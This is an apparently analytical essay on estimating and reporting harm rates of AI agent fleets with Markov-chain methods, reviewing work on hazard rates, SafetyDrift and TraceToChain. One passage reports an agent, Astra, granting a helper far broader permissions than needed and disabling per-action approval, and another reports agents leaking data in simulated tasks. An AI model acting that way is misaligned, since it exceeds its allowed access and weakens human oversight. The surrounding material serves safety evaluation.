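The safe route earns 80*n* points over *n* trips. The short route has the higher expected total through 22 trips, and the safe route has it from the 23rd on. The short route's expected total never exceeds 8,910 points, however long the robot operates.

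All these figures are ensemble averages. An evaluator who followed a fleet of robots for 50 trips and pooled the results would find the short route worse, without knowing any ergodic theory. The mistake is to average over first trips, when every robot is still intact, and apply the result to the fiftieth. The robot example is therefore a sound objection to the common practice of measuring short runs and deploying long ones, but not to pooled rates in general.

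Both averages for this robot end up at zero, so its rewards are asymptotically ergodic, but they are not strictly ergodic because the average over first trips is 89. Baumann and colleagues still list absorbing states among the things that break ergodicity, because they had assumed that every state can be reached from every other. Their theorem about asymptotic ergodicity does not require this, so a fatal state by itself breaks only strict ergodicity.

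### Wealth multiplies, but most harms add

The best-known example in this literature is a coin-toss game. In Baumann and colleagues' version, an agent starts with 100 points and can stake all its points on each toss of a fair coin. Heads adds 50% and tails takes away 40%, so expected wealth grows by 5% per toss. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical agent loses about 5% per toss. After 100 tosses, expected wealth is about 13,000 points, but an agent with 50 heads and 50 tails has about half a point left.

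The physicist Ole Peters used examples like this in *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019) to argue that the standard theory of choice under risk averages over parallel worlds, when it should use the growth rate of one person's wealth over time. Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang replied in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (2020) that expected utility theory makes no ergodic assumption. It weights the possible outcomes of a decision by their probabilities, and applies just as well to a decision made only once. In the coin game, maximizing the growth rate leads to the same choices as maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth, a standard utility function, so the two sides disagree mainly about why that is the right thing to maximize.

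For harm rates, it matters more that the game's expected score depends heavily on very rare runs. Over half of the expected 13,000 points comes from runs with at least 71 heads in 100 tosses, which happen only about once in 60,000 runs. Even a fleet of a thousand players would almost certainly end up far below its expected total, so the ensemble average is a poor guide for the fleet as well as for the individual.

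A fleet's average is much more reliable when harms add than when outcomes multiply, as in the coin game. An agent in the four-state example causes at most one harm per day, and yesterday's harms do not multiply today's, so no single run can dominate the average for a large fleet. The long-run rates of fresh runs have a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the average over 1,000 independent runs will usually lie within about 0.002 of 0.0209. A single run can still differ from the average, as in the coin game, but here the gap comes from the split between N and T and does not depend on multiplication.

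But some harms may compound. In one case flagged in the OpenAI report, an employee asked Astra to set up a helper that would run every hour and fix failing tests. Astra gave the helper far broader permissions than the job required and turned off approval for individual actions. Such a helper can also cause harm, and if it can create further helpers, the harm may grow in proportion to its current size. A few runs could then account for most of the expected harm, and a sample of ordinary size would probably miss them.

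### How far a pooled rate can be stretched

The pooled rate is sound for estimating the total harm from a large fleet if its runs start like the sampled ones and last as long. The running example shows roughly how large the errors become when those conditions don't hold.

A customer who rents one fresh agent for 250 days and relies on the fleet's rate will plan for five harms. Nine in ten such customers get an agent that settles in N and will usually see no harm, while the tenth should expect nearly fifty. A plan for five suits neither group, and a larger sample of agents would not improve it.

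Extrapolating from a short pilot is a less drastic error but harder to notice. The 30-day rate of 0.0142 gives about 3,600 harms for 1,000 fresh agents over 250 days, when the true expected number is 5,000.

The largest error occurs when the deployed agents start differently from the measured ones. If the company measures fresh agents for the full 250 days and then deploys 1,000 agents with inherited memory, it will again predict 5,000 harms when it should expect about 24,000. It could correct the forecast by reweighting its data to the new mix of starts, but only if it had sampled both kinds of start and recorded which kind each run had, and those data would already give it a separate rate for each.

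## The case for a rate for each start and regime

A customer who relies on a single agent gets one run, and in the four-state example that run's long-run harm rate is either 0.001 or 0.2, never the gain of 0.0209. The customer needs both class rates and the probability of each, given how the agent started. An engineer who wants to reduce the harm needs the same numbers to tell which repair would work.

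### The customer and the engineer

*Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the customer's problem with a file-hosting service. A user has a 20% chance of a fast connection, at 2,000 kB per second, and an 80% chance of a slow one, at 20 kB per second. The average is 416 kB per second, a speed that no user gets. It is still a reasonable measure of the server's overall performance, so the administrator may want to raise it, but a user cares more about the chance of getting a fast connection.

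The engineer's problem is to decide what to repair. About 96% of the long-run harm from fresh starts comes from the trapped tenth of runs, and for inherited starts the share is 99.5%. An engineer who picks fresh runs at random for inspection will therefore spend nine tenths of the time on agents that cause 4% of the harm. The following table compares three possible repairs for fresh starts:

| Repair | Gain from F | Share of runs trapped | Harm rate of a trapped run |
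|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0209 | 10% | 0.2 |
| Halve the harm in the normal regime | 0.0205 | 10% | 0.2 |
| Halve the harm in the trapped regime | 0.0109 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Halve the chance of getting trapped | 0.0110 | 5% | 0.2 |

Making the normal regime safer does almost nothing to reduce the fleet's harm, although nine in ten agents are in it. Reducing the harm inside the trap and making the trap rarer help the fleet equally, but they involve different work. The engineer might reduce the harm by removing permissions that trapped agents misuse, while making the trap rarer requires finding out what happens in the first days of a run, before it settles. The pooled rate alone gives no reason to choose any of the three repairs.

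### Two meanings of a harm limit

Suppose a regulator or a contract requires an average harm rate of at most 0.03. This limit could apply to the expected long-run rate or to each run's own long-run rate. Fresh starts meet the limit in expectation, at 0.0209. But one fresh run in ten violates it under the second reading, because its average settles at 0.2 and eventually stays above 0.03.

| Starts | Expected long-run rate | Meets 0.03 in expectation | Share of runs within 0.03 |
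|---|---|---|---|
| All fresh | 0.0209 | Yes | 90% |
| All inherited | 0.1005 | No | 50% |
| 90% fresh, 10% inherited | 0.0289 | Yes | 86% |

The mixed fleet in the last row meets the limit in expectation even though one run in seven is trapped. An expected rate gives little information about how many runs break a limit. Harm rates cannot be negative, so with an expected rate of 0.0209, the share of runs at or above 0.03 can be anywhere from zero to 0.0209/0.03, or about 70%.

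Ross and Varadarajan studied this distinction in the operations research paper *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (1989). A policy meets a sample-path constraint if the time average of some cost stays within a given value with probability one. They found that this constraint is equivalent to a limit on the expected average for some classes of decision problem, but leads to different policies in many others. For a fixed policy, the two constraints always agree if there is only one closed class, because every run then settles at the same rate.

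Their later paper, *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (1991), covers problems with several closed classes. It shows that if any policy meets the constraint, some policy that depends only on the current state also meets it and achieves nearly the highest possible reward. The proof divides the states into recurrent classes and transient states, much as one does to compute absorption probabilities.

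A limit on the expected rate can also lead to plans that nobody would keep to. Suppose a fresh agent earns the same amount on every working day, in either regime, and its operator can pause it at any time. Under an expected limit of 0.03, the best plan is never to pause, since the gain from F is 0.0209. If the run then ends up in T, applying the same limit from that point on would let the agent work on only 15% of days, because 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03. The original plan keeps it working every day, because the expected rate also counts runs that turn out better.

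This conflicts with Bellman's principle of optimality, which requires the rest of an optimal plan to stay optimal from whatever state the process has reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that when there are several closed classes, limits on expected frequencies can make the only optimal policy violate this principle, while limits on sample-path frequencies avoid the problem.

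A limit on the expected harm rate can even give a developer a reason to split a fleet. Suppose an agent can switch from a careful mode, with a harm rate of 0.001, to a more profitable careless mode, with a rate of 0.2, but can never switch back. To earn as much as possible within an expected rate of 0.03, the developer would pick about 15% of the agents at random at the start and make them careless. The same limit applied to each run would allow no careless agents. Brázdil and colleagues use a similar one-way choice to show that the best policy for an expected average may need both randomness and memory, because it has to choose at random once and then remember the result.

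Requiring every run to stay within 0.03 may be too strict, since a single trapped run in a million would violate the requirement. Brázdil and colleagues study a more flexible version, which they call the satisfaction objective, based on the probability that a run's long-run average stays within a given limit. A sample-path constraint is the special case that requires this probability to be 1. Here, it is 0.9 for fresh starts and 0.5 for inherited ones.

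Some runs may not have a long-run average. If an agent's behaviour depends on its whole history, it could be quiet for ten days, harmful for a hundred, quiet for a thousand and so on, and its average would never settle. For costs, Brázdil and colleagues therefore use the upper limit, the highest level to which the running average keeps returning. This problem does not arise with a fixed finite chain.

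A limit on each run also needs a stated period, because a single harm in the first 33 days puts even a normal run above 0.03 for a while.

### Patterns that last and patterns that fade

The class rates and absorption probabilities give the long-run average from every start. They do not show regular cycles in harm, such as those of an agent that causes trouble only on the day of its weekly clean-up job. *Persistent-Transient Policy Evaluation for Markov Chains via Minimal Peripheral Quotients* (Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) gives a method for describing both the averages and the cycles, and for separating them from effects that die out. The paper covers Markov chains in general and does not test AI agents.

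The method starts with a list *x* that gives one number to each state. Multiplying it by the transition matrix, to get *Px*, replaces each number by its expected value one step later. For some lists, this only multiplies every entry by the same number λ:

*Px* = λ*x*

Such a λ is an eigenvalue of *P*, and *x* is an eigenvector. Over *t* steps, *P* multiplies *x* by λᵗ. No eigenvalue of a transition matrix is larger than one in size, because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. The pattern in *x* fades if λ is smaller than one in size and lasts forever if its size is exactly one.

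The four-state example has the eigenvalues 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 1. A list with 1 for F and 0 elsewhere belongs to 0.9, because it gives the probability of being in F, which shrinks by a tenth each day. The probabilities of ending up in T (0.1 from F, 0.5 from I, 0 from N and 1 from T) belong to 1, because the expected value of tomorrow's probability is today's probability. The probabilities of ending up in N also belong to 1, for the same reason.

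An eigenvalue can have size one without being 1. If a chain alternates strictly between two states, the list (1, −1) turns into (−1, 1) after one step and back after two, so its eigenvalue is −1. Longer cycles have complex eigenvalues of size one. The peripheral subspace consists of all lists of real numbers that are sums of multiples of these lasting patterns.

### Counting the lasting patterns

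The dimension of the peripheral subspace is the number of independent patterns that last. It equals the sum of the periods of the closed classes, for the following reasons:

1. If a closed class has period *d*, its states fall into *d* groups that a run visits in a fixed rotation. A class without a cycle has period 1 and a single group.
2. Take the list with 1 for the states in one group and 0 for the rest of the class. Each step moves the 1s to the group before it in the rotation, and after *d* steps they are back where they started. The pattern therefore never fades. There is one such pattern for each group, so the class contributes *d* of them.
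3. No other lasting pattern exists inside the class. By a standard theorem about such matrices, a class with period *d* has exactly *d* eigenvalues of size one.
4. Transient states add none, because every run eventually leaves them. They do get values in the existing patterns. A transient state's value is the probability that a run from there ends up in the given class, in step with the given group.

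The four-state example has two closed classes, each with period 1, so it has two lasting patterns, which are the two lists of absorption probabilities. When every closed class has period 1, the class rates and absorption probabilities therefore fully describe the lasting part of expected harm.

Xu and Aggarwal's central result, the minimal quotient theorem, is that the peripheral subspace is the smallest subspace one can set aside so that the rest shrinks to zero. Setting a subspace aside means treating two lists as the same whenever their difference lies in it, and the result is called a quotient. Suppose *P* never moves a list out of the subspace. Then what remains shrinks to zero if and only if the subspace contains the whole peripheral subspace, because any lasting pattern left out survives in the quotient with an eigenvalue of size one, while including them all leaves only eigenvalues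 of size less than one.

### Splitting harm into two parts

The theorem lets Xu and Aggarwal split any reward into a lasting part and a transient part:

*r* = *g*⋆ + (*I* − *P*)*v*

Here *r* lists the reward in each state, which for harm rates is the harm signal. The persistent profile *g*⋆, starred to distinguish it from the gain *g*, lies in the peripheral subspace. The transient part *v* is the extra harm, or the harm avoided, as the agent approaches the lasting regime.

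The split is not unique until one fixes a zero point for *v*, rather as heights need a sea level. Xu and Aggarwal choose one state, called an anchor, in each group of each closed class and set *v* to zero there. For any other state, *v* is then the expected total difference between the actual harm and the persistent profile before the run first reaches an anchor. With N and T as anchors, the four-state example gives:

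| State | Harm signal *r* | Persistent profile *g*⋆ | Transient part *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 0.0209 | −0.209 |
| I | 0 | 0.1005 | −1.005 |
| N | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| T | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

A fresh run does no harm for ten days on average, so it ends up with 0.209 fewer harms than its gain would predict. An inherited run ends up with about one fewer than its gain would predict.

The classical theory has a similar formula, *r* = *g* + (*I* − *P*)*b*, where *g* is the gain and *b* is the bias. The gain has only one value on each closed class, so the bias combines the effects of any cycle within a class with start-up effects. Xu and Aggarwal prove that the long-run average of *g*⋆ is the gain, and that the bias equals *v* plus a correction for the cycles, up to a shift that depends only on the choice of zero point. If no closed class has a cycle, the correction is zero and the two formulas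 agree up to that shift.

A process that alternates between rewards of 0 and 2 shows the difference. Its gain is 1, and its bias is −1/2 in one state and 1/2 in the other. The process has no start-up phase, so the bias is not a start-up effect. In the new split, *g*⋆ is (0, 2) and *v* is zero. Both descriptions are correct and predict the same totals. Xu and Aggarwal stress that their method reorganizes the information in the gain and bias without adding any.

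The reorganization can still help an engineer choose a repair. Xu and Aggarwal's example is RotorNet, a computer network that rewires its optical links on a fixed cycle and gets a burst of transmission errors around each rewiring. An average alone cannot distinguish these recurring errors from a one-time backlog at start-up. Engineers have to change the schedule or the hardware to reduce the recurring errors, and neither change would fix the backlog.

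Their experiments use only artificial chains. In one with 82 states and two closed classes, of periods 2 and 3, they estimated the persistent profile from simulated steps. The largest error for any state was about 0.03, compared with 0.45 when using the exact gain but ignoring the cycles. Estimating the whole transition matrix and computing the split from it reduced the error to about 0.01, so an evaluator with a small model does not need their estimator. Either way, the evaluator has to find the closed classes first, and the number of samples needed to guarantee this grows as the rarest transition becomes rarer.

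### A trap that alternates

To show how much a cycle can hide, we can replace T in the running example with two states, T₁ and T₂, that strictly alternate. A day in T₁ never causes a harm, and a day in T₂ causes one with probability 0.4. Runs enter the trap at T₁, with the same probabilities as before. This cycle is invented, but researchers have observed two-step cycles in language models.

The class rate is still 0.2, and none of the gains change. The closed classes now have periods 1 and 2, so there are three lasting patterns instead of two. The expected harm of a trapped run alternates indefinitely between 0 and 0.4 from one day to the next.

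The fleet's rate hardly moves. Count the starting day as day 0. A fresh run enters the trap on day *k* with probability 0.01 × 0.9ᵏ⁻¹. Adding up these probabilities over odd days gives 0.01/(1 − 0.81), or about 0.0526, and the even days account for the remaining 0.0474. Runs that entered on an odd day are in T₂ on even days, and the other trapped runs are in T₂ on odd days. Once nearly all runs have settled, the fleet's rate is therefore

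- on even days: 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.0526 × 0.4 ≈ 0.0220
- on odd days: 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.0474 × 0.4 ≈ 0.0198

For 1,000 agents, this means about 22 expected harms on one day and 20 on the next, a difference usually too small to distinguish from chance on any given pair of days. The swings in individual runs almost cancel because the runs enter the trap on different days. If a faulty update trapped the same tenth of the fleet on a single day, those agents would swing together, and the fleet's rate would alternate between 0.0009 and 0.0409.

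Now suppose an auditor checks every agent on every second day. The measured harm rate for the whole fleet will be either 0.0198 or 0.0220, which is nearly right. But a single trapped agent will appear either to cause no harm, which makes it look safer than a normal agent, or to cause harm at twice its true rate. If the audits fall on even days, about 5% of runs will appear trapped, with a rate of 0.4, when in fact 10% are trapped, with a rate of 0.2. The auditor underestimates how common the trap is and overestimates how bad it is, and the two errors nearly cancel in the fleet average.

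Auditing on randomly chosen days, or on two days in a row, avoids this problem. A fixed interval is risky whenever an agent's work follows a calendar. Xu and Aggarwal point out that a system on a fixed schedule has a periodic chain even if everything else about it is random, because its position in the schedule is part of its state. If an agent works a five-day week, auditing it every Friday samples only one of the five phases.

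### Too many numbers to govern by

One objection is that a regulator cannot work with a list of rates. With *m* closed classes and *k* kinds of start, a full report needs *m* class rates and *k*(*m* − 1) absorption probabilities. That is four numbers for the running example, but 45 for an agent with five regimes and ten kinds of start, which is more than most contracts would list.

But people already use rules that combine an average with a guarantee for individual cases. Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský (2015), in *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a paid download service that promises an average speed of 10 Mbps, at least 5 Mbps on 95% of connections, and at least 8 Mbps on 80%. They show how to find the policy with the best expected average among those that meet such guarantees. For a single reward, the computing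 time is polynomial in the size of the model.

A similar rule for harm might require, for each kind of start, an expected rate of at most 0.03 and at least 95% of runs within 0.03. Fresh starts currently meet the first requirement but not the second, because only 90% of runs stay within the limit. An update that halved the chance of getting trapped would let them just meet both. Inherited starts would still fail both after the update, with an expected rate of 0.0508 and only 75% of runs within the limit. The rule needs two numbers for each kind of start, however many regimes the agent has.

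Such a rule does little to limit the worst runs. In another of Chatterjee and colleagues' examples, a vendor limits how often 95% of its customers receive a catalogue, but may still send catalogues very often to the remaining 5%. Similarly, if 95% of runs settle at a harm rate of 0.001, the other 5% could have a rate as high as 0.58 without pushing the expected rate above 0.03. Also reporting the class rate of the worst known regime would reveal such a high rate.

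When a guarantee covers several kinds of harm, it also matters whether the limits apply separately or together. Suppose 5% of runs leak too much data and a different 5% delete too many files. Each limit holds for 95% of runs, but only 90% of runs meet both. Chatterjee and colleagues call the requirement conjunctive if each limit has its own percentage, and joint if the same runs must meet all the limits. A customer who cares about both harms needs the joint version.

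### Regimes that depend on the analyst

A more serious objection is that nobody observes closed classes directly. An analyst has to decide which combinations of an agent's memory, files and permissions count as the same state, and different choices can produce different classes. The rate for each regime might then depend as much on those choices as on the agent.

Drawing too many distinctions does limited damage. An analyst who splits the normal regime into agents that handle invoices and agents that handle email may get two classes instead of one. Both will have a rate of about 0.001, so the analyst can merge them again. The main drawback is that each estimate uses less data.

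Drawing too few states is worse. Suppose an analyst merges N and T into a single state called "settled". The model then has one closed class and, if all the data come from fresh starts, a rate of 0.0209. But harms in that state will cluster in particular runs. The chance of a harm is about 0.19 on the day after a harm, because the run is almost certainly in T, and about 0.017 on the day after a day without one. If the settled state had a fixed harm probability, the two figures would be the same. A large gap is evidence that the analyst has merged different regimes, although a cycle like the one between T₁ and T₂ could make this comparison misleading.

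A guarantee for individual runs avoids much of the difficulty, because the share of runs within a limit depends only on how many harms each run causes. An analyst can measure that share without defining states or finding closed classes. The engineer still needs the regimes to find the cause of the harms, but the regulator and the customer can rely on a number that does not depend on how the analyst defined those regimes.

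This works only if the guarantee covers a stated period. In the leaky version of the example, where a normal run has a 0.0001 chance each day of moving into T, the long-run share within 0.03 drops from 90% to zero. Over the first 250 days, though, the leak traps only about 2% more of the fresh runs. Cycles are just as sensitive to small changes. If a run in the alternating trap has a 1% chance each day of staying in its current state, the exact cycle disappears and the number of lasting patterns falls from three to two. But the expected swing of a trapped run takes about 34 days to shrink by half, so an auditor who visits every second day for a month would still get the wrong rate.

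## The case for reporting the time to harm

A long-run average gives no weight to a harm that happens only once. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of deleting its customer's only database, and the customer shuts it down for good if that happens. The only closed class is "shut down", where no harm occurs, so the agent's long-run harm rate is zero. The rate would also be zero if the daily chance were one in ten, or if the agent never deleted anything.

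*Beyond discounted returns* (2023), a paper on planning under uncertain probabilities, describes this as an important limitation of the average. In its medical example, doctors want a patient to survive until discharge, but they also care about the patient's condition before then.

Expected total harm does distinguish the harmless agent from the other two, each of which eventually deletes one database. But the total is one deletion for both of those agents, even though their daily chances of deletion differ. Only the time to harm shows that one takes a thousand days on average to delete the database and the other takes ten.

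Total harm also becomes infinite when harm continues at a steady rate, as it does in N and T. Dewanto and Gallagher recount that Howard studied the average for this reason, while David Blackwell tried giving later rewards less weight. A policy is now called Blackwell optimal if it is best whenever that discount is small enough. The agent with the lower daily chance is better by this standard, because its harm tends to come later and so counts for slightly less. This ranks the two agents, but a customer still doesn't learn how likely a deletion is during a one-year contract.

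If the operator in the running example permanently shut down every agent after its first harm, the gain would be the same misleading zero from all four states. For 1,000 fresh agents over 250 days, this rule would cut the expected number of harms from about 5,000 to about 290. That is a large improvement, but a developer who advertised a long-run harm rate of zero would be leaving out the remaining 290 harms.

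### First passage, hazard and horizon

The first-passage time is the number of steps until a run first reaches a given state or event, here its first harm. The finite-horizon probability is the chance that the first harm happens within a stated number of steps. The hazard at a given step is the chance that a harm happens at that step if none has happened before.

All of these follow from one recursion. Let *u*ₙ(*s*) be the probability that a run starting in state *s* gets through *n* days without a harm. It has to avoid harm today, and then get through *n* − 1 more days from wherever it is tomorrow:

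*u*ₙ(*s*) = (1 − *h*(*s*)) · Σ *P*(*s*, *s*′) · *u*ₙ₋₁(*s*′), with *u*₀ = 1

A run in N gets through *n* days with probability 0.999ⁿ, and a run in T with probability 0.8ⁿ. A day in F is harmless, so

*u*ₙ(F) = 0.9 · *u*ₙ₋₁(F) + 0.09 × 0.999ⁿ⁻¹ + 0.01 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹

which has the solution (with rounded coefficients)

*u*ₙ(F) = 0.909 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.191 × 0.9ⁿ − 0.1 × 0.8ⁿ

After 30 days, the probability of no harm is 0.890, so the chance of at least one harm is about 11%. After 365 days, almost a year and a half of work, only the first term still matters. It equals 0.631, so the chance of at least one harm is about 37%.

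The mean time to the first harm is 1,000 days from N and 5 days from T. From F it is 10 + 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 5, or about 910 days. The mean from F can mislead as badly as a pooled rate, because fresh runs that fall into the trap cause their first harm after about 15 days on average. The finite-horizon probability at several horizons is more informative.

### Why a harm rate is not a hazard

The recursion gives the correct chance of harm within a given number of days. If the gain is instead treated as a constant daily chance of harm, the result for fresh starts is 1 − (1 − 0.0209)³⁰, or 47%, within 30 days and 1 − (1 − 0.0209)³⁶⁵, or 99.96%, within 365. The table compares these figures with the correct ones.

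| Start and method | Harm within 30 days | Harm within 365 days |
|---|---|---|
| F, correct | 11% | 37% |
| F, gain read as a constant hazard | 47% | 99.96% |
| I, correct | 47% | 65% |
| I, gain read as a constant hazard | 96% | over 99.99% |

The gain counts every harm, and most harms come from a few runs that cause one after another. A trapped run causes nearly fifty harms in a working year, but a hazard would count only the first. Reading the gain as a hazard therefore overstates the risk that a run with no harms so far will cause one.

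The true hazard for fresh runs is zero on the first day, peaks at about 0.006 on the eighth, and then falls towards 0.001. By then, almost every run that entered T has already caused a harm, so the runs that haven't caused one are nearly all in N. Over the same period, the fleet's harm rate climbs towards 0.0209.

Counting only first harms removes most, but not all, of this error. If an evaluator runs a 30-day pilot with fresh agents and divides the number of first harms by the total days worked, counting each agent's days only through its first harm, the rate is about 0.0039 per day. Assuming this rate stays constant gives a 76% chance that a run will cause a harm within 365 days, about twice the true share. The same pilot underestimates the fleet's total harm, so a short pilot can overestimate one long-run measure while underestimating another.

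A large experiment with language models shows a similar pattern, although its event is a broken commitment rather than a harm. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, adapted a psychology test in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. Their agents could wait for up to 20 steps, and taking the early reward ended the run. Across 84,540 runs, the agent took the early reward at the first step in 6.2% of runs and by the end in 17.6%. A constant hazard of 6.2% per step would have brought the total to 72%. After the first step, the hazard averaged about 0.7% per step.

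Part of that drop may come from mixing different agents. Bogdanov and colleagues pooled eight models. Some gave in mostly at the start, some had a second peak late in the run, and others had a low and nearly flat hazard. They also told some agents to act as a child and others to act as an adult, and the odds of giving in at any step were more than eight times as high for the child role. The agents most likely to give in did so early, which left a group less likely to give in, so the pooled hazard would have fallen even if no agent's hazard had changed.

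The same question has come up in research on how agents' success depends on task length. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of the time a human would need, which would give each agent a half-life. He withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted curves that allow the hazard rate to change and found that it declined for every model. On this analysis, assuming a constant hazard rate underestimates an agent's success on tasks longer than the one it completes half the time, and overestimates its success on shorter ones.

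But these data can't show that the hazard declines within a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve when the hazard within each task is constant, or even rising. In the running example, too, N and T both have constant hazards, yet the hazard for all fresh runs falls after the eighth day.

Zhao also tested whether the start of a long task is as hard as the same steps on their own, using chains of simple arithmetic. In the first experiment, an open model, Qwen3-8B, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when those were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when the task went on to step 48. In three further experiments, one with a different model, accuracy on the early steps was also lower when the task was longer. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to account for most of the effect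 in Qwen and about half in the other model. These experiments measured arithmetic errors, not harm, but they are a reason to doubt that a 30-day pilot always matches the first 30 days of a year-long job, especially if the agent receives a year's worth of material at the start.

### Runs that end before any harm

An agent may finish its task, or its owner may retire it, before it causes any harm. Statisticians call these competing events. Suppose that on each day a run in N has a 0.001 chance of causing its first harm and a separate 0.004 chance of being retired. Since 0.001/(0.001 + 0.004) = 0.2, one run in five causes harm before it is retired, and the other four are retired without causing any.

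The Kaplan–Meier method, the usual way to estimate the time to an event, overstates the chance of harm if the analyst treats retired agents as though they were still running but no longer observed. It would put the chance of a harm within 1,000 days at 63%, and the estimate would keep rising towards 100%. If retirement is unrelated to risk, 63% is what the chance would be if nobody ever retired an agent. When agents are retired, the correct figure is 20%.

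Drug trials face this problem when patients die before a possible side effect appears. Rufibach, Beyersmann and colleagues (2024), in *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)*, summarize a comparison of methods across 17 trials and 186 types of side effect. Kaplan–Meier estimates that ignored competing events were too high by a factor of about 1.2 on average and five in the worst case. Converting a rate into a probability by assuming a constant hazard, while also ignoring competing events, doubled the estimate on average. Rufibach and colleagues recommend the Aalen–Johansen estimator. For each moment, it multiplies the chance that a patient has so far had neither the side effect nor a competing event by the chance that such a patient has the side effect at that moment, then adds up the results.

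In those trials, assuming a constant hazard caused little error once the analysts had allowed for competing events. This may not hold for agents. In the running example, no event competes with the first harm, and the shape of the hazard alone can double an estimate because two groups of runs differ two-hundredfold in daily risk.

### TraceToChain: one distribution behind several metrics

TraceToChain, the method in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, applies first-passage mathematics to agents' recorded steps, or traces. Its transient states are clusters of steps such as "plan", "tool call" and "retry", and its absorbing states are success and failure. The probability of success within *d* steps is then

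(*I* − *Q*ᵈ)(*I* − *Q*)⁻¹*R*

where *R* holds the exits to success. This is the formula for absorption probabilities with one extra factor, which removes the runs that would succeed only after step *d*. In the running example, it gives the chance that a fresh run has entered T within *d* days as 0.1 × (1 − 0.9ᵈ), or about 6.5% after ten days.

The paper uses this distribution to connect measures that benchmarks report separately. For an agent whose chance of eventual success is *p*:

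- pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.
- passᵏ, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, is *p*ᵏ.
- The reliability decay curve is the chance of success within *d* steps, for each *d*.

The researchers imagine a refund agent that succeeds on 72% of attempts. Its pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, would be 99.8%, while its pass⁵, the chance that all five succeed, would be only 19%.

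Both formulas assume that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. If the agent always succeeded on 72% of tasks and never on the rest, pass@5 and pass⁵ would both be 72%. The paper therefore suggests using the gap between the measured passᵏ and *p*ᵏ as a sign of hidden differences in the chance of success. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a case in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at customer-service tasks. If every attempt had that same independent chance, eight attempts would all succeed about 2% of the time, but the measured figure was 25%. Most of the variation seems to be between tasks, with the model nearly always completing some and rarely completing others. For harm, the same comparison could reveal that the chance of a first harm depends on where the agent starts.

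The name "reliability decay curve" can be confusing. Khanal and colleagues, who introduced it, plot passᵏ against task length, from under five minutes of human work to over two hours. Their curve usually falls as tasks get longer, whereas TraceToChain's can only rise, because more steps give a run more chances to succeed.

The best evidence for TraceToChain is a test on seven simulated frameworks, in which its curves stayed within 0.053 of the held-out data. The researchers generated those traces from chains that could end only in success or failure. The test therefore shows that the method can recover such a chain from noisy records, but it doesn't show whether real agents behave like one.

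An agent in an endless loop does not fit such a chain. Suppose there are five clusters, and the records contain 1,000 "retry" steps, each followed by another "retry". The method adds one to the count for each of the seven possible next states, including success and failure. The fitted chain therefore moves from "retry" to success with probability 1/1,007 and to failure with the same probability, and it leaves "retry" after about 168 steps on average. Ten times as much data would raise this average to about 1,670 steps, but no amount of data would make the loop endless. The fitted chain would also count half of the runs that end directly from "retry" as successes, although the records contain no such successes.

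The method's own checks would not catch this. One compares the predicted success times only with those of successful runs, so it excludes runs that loop until they reach a step limit. The other tests for dependence on earlier steps, and a perfect loop has none. An evaluator could avoid the problem by adding a third absorbing state, "stuck", for runs that keep repeating themselves, and also reporting the time to reach it.

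Khanal and colleagues use a similar first-passage time, the "meltdown onset point". It is the first step at which the variety of an agent's recent tool calls jumps above a set level, and it is infinite if that never happens. Among ten open models, the most capable had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19%. But this measure would also miss the simplest kind of loop, in which an agent repeats a single call, because those calls have no variety.

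### SafetyDrift: when agents leak data

In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) use first-passage probabilities for harm itself. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet carry out 40 office and programming tasks several times each in a simulated environment, producing 357 traces. After every step, they rated the risk as safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated, based on the most sensitive data the agent had read, the most powerful tool it had used, and whether its action could be undone. For example, reading customer records and then emailing someone outside the company counts as a violation.

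| Type of task | Traces | Violations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | 4% |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | 3% |
| All | 357 | 186 | 52% |

The pooled 52% is far from the rate for every type of task. The 100% for communication may be too high, because the labels depend on which tools an agent used, not what it sent. An agent that removed all personal details before emailing a summary could still have been labeled a violator.

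Pooling the tasks also put the risk levels in the wrong order. In the pooled data, an agent at the mild level had a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 29.5% at the critical level. Dhodapkar and Pishori explain that mild states came disproportionately from communication and research tasks, while critical states came from all types. They report that within each task type, the higher levels were riskier.

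Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the chance of a violation in communication tasks is 85% from a mild state and 95% from a critical one, while in technical tasks it is 2% from a mild state and 4% from a critical one. If half the mild states but only 30% of the critical ones come from communication tasks, the pooled chances are 43.5% from mild and 31.3% from critical. Mild states look more dangerous only because more of them come from communication tasks, where violations are much more likely. A monitor that used the pooled figures would therefore alert too early in technical tasks and too late in communication tasks.

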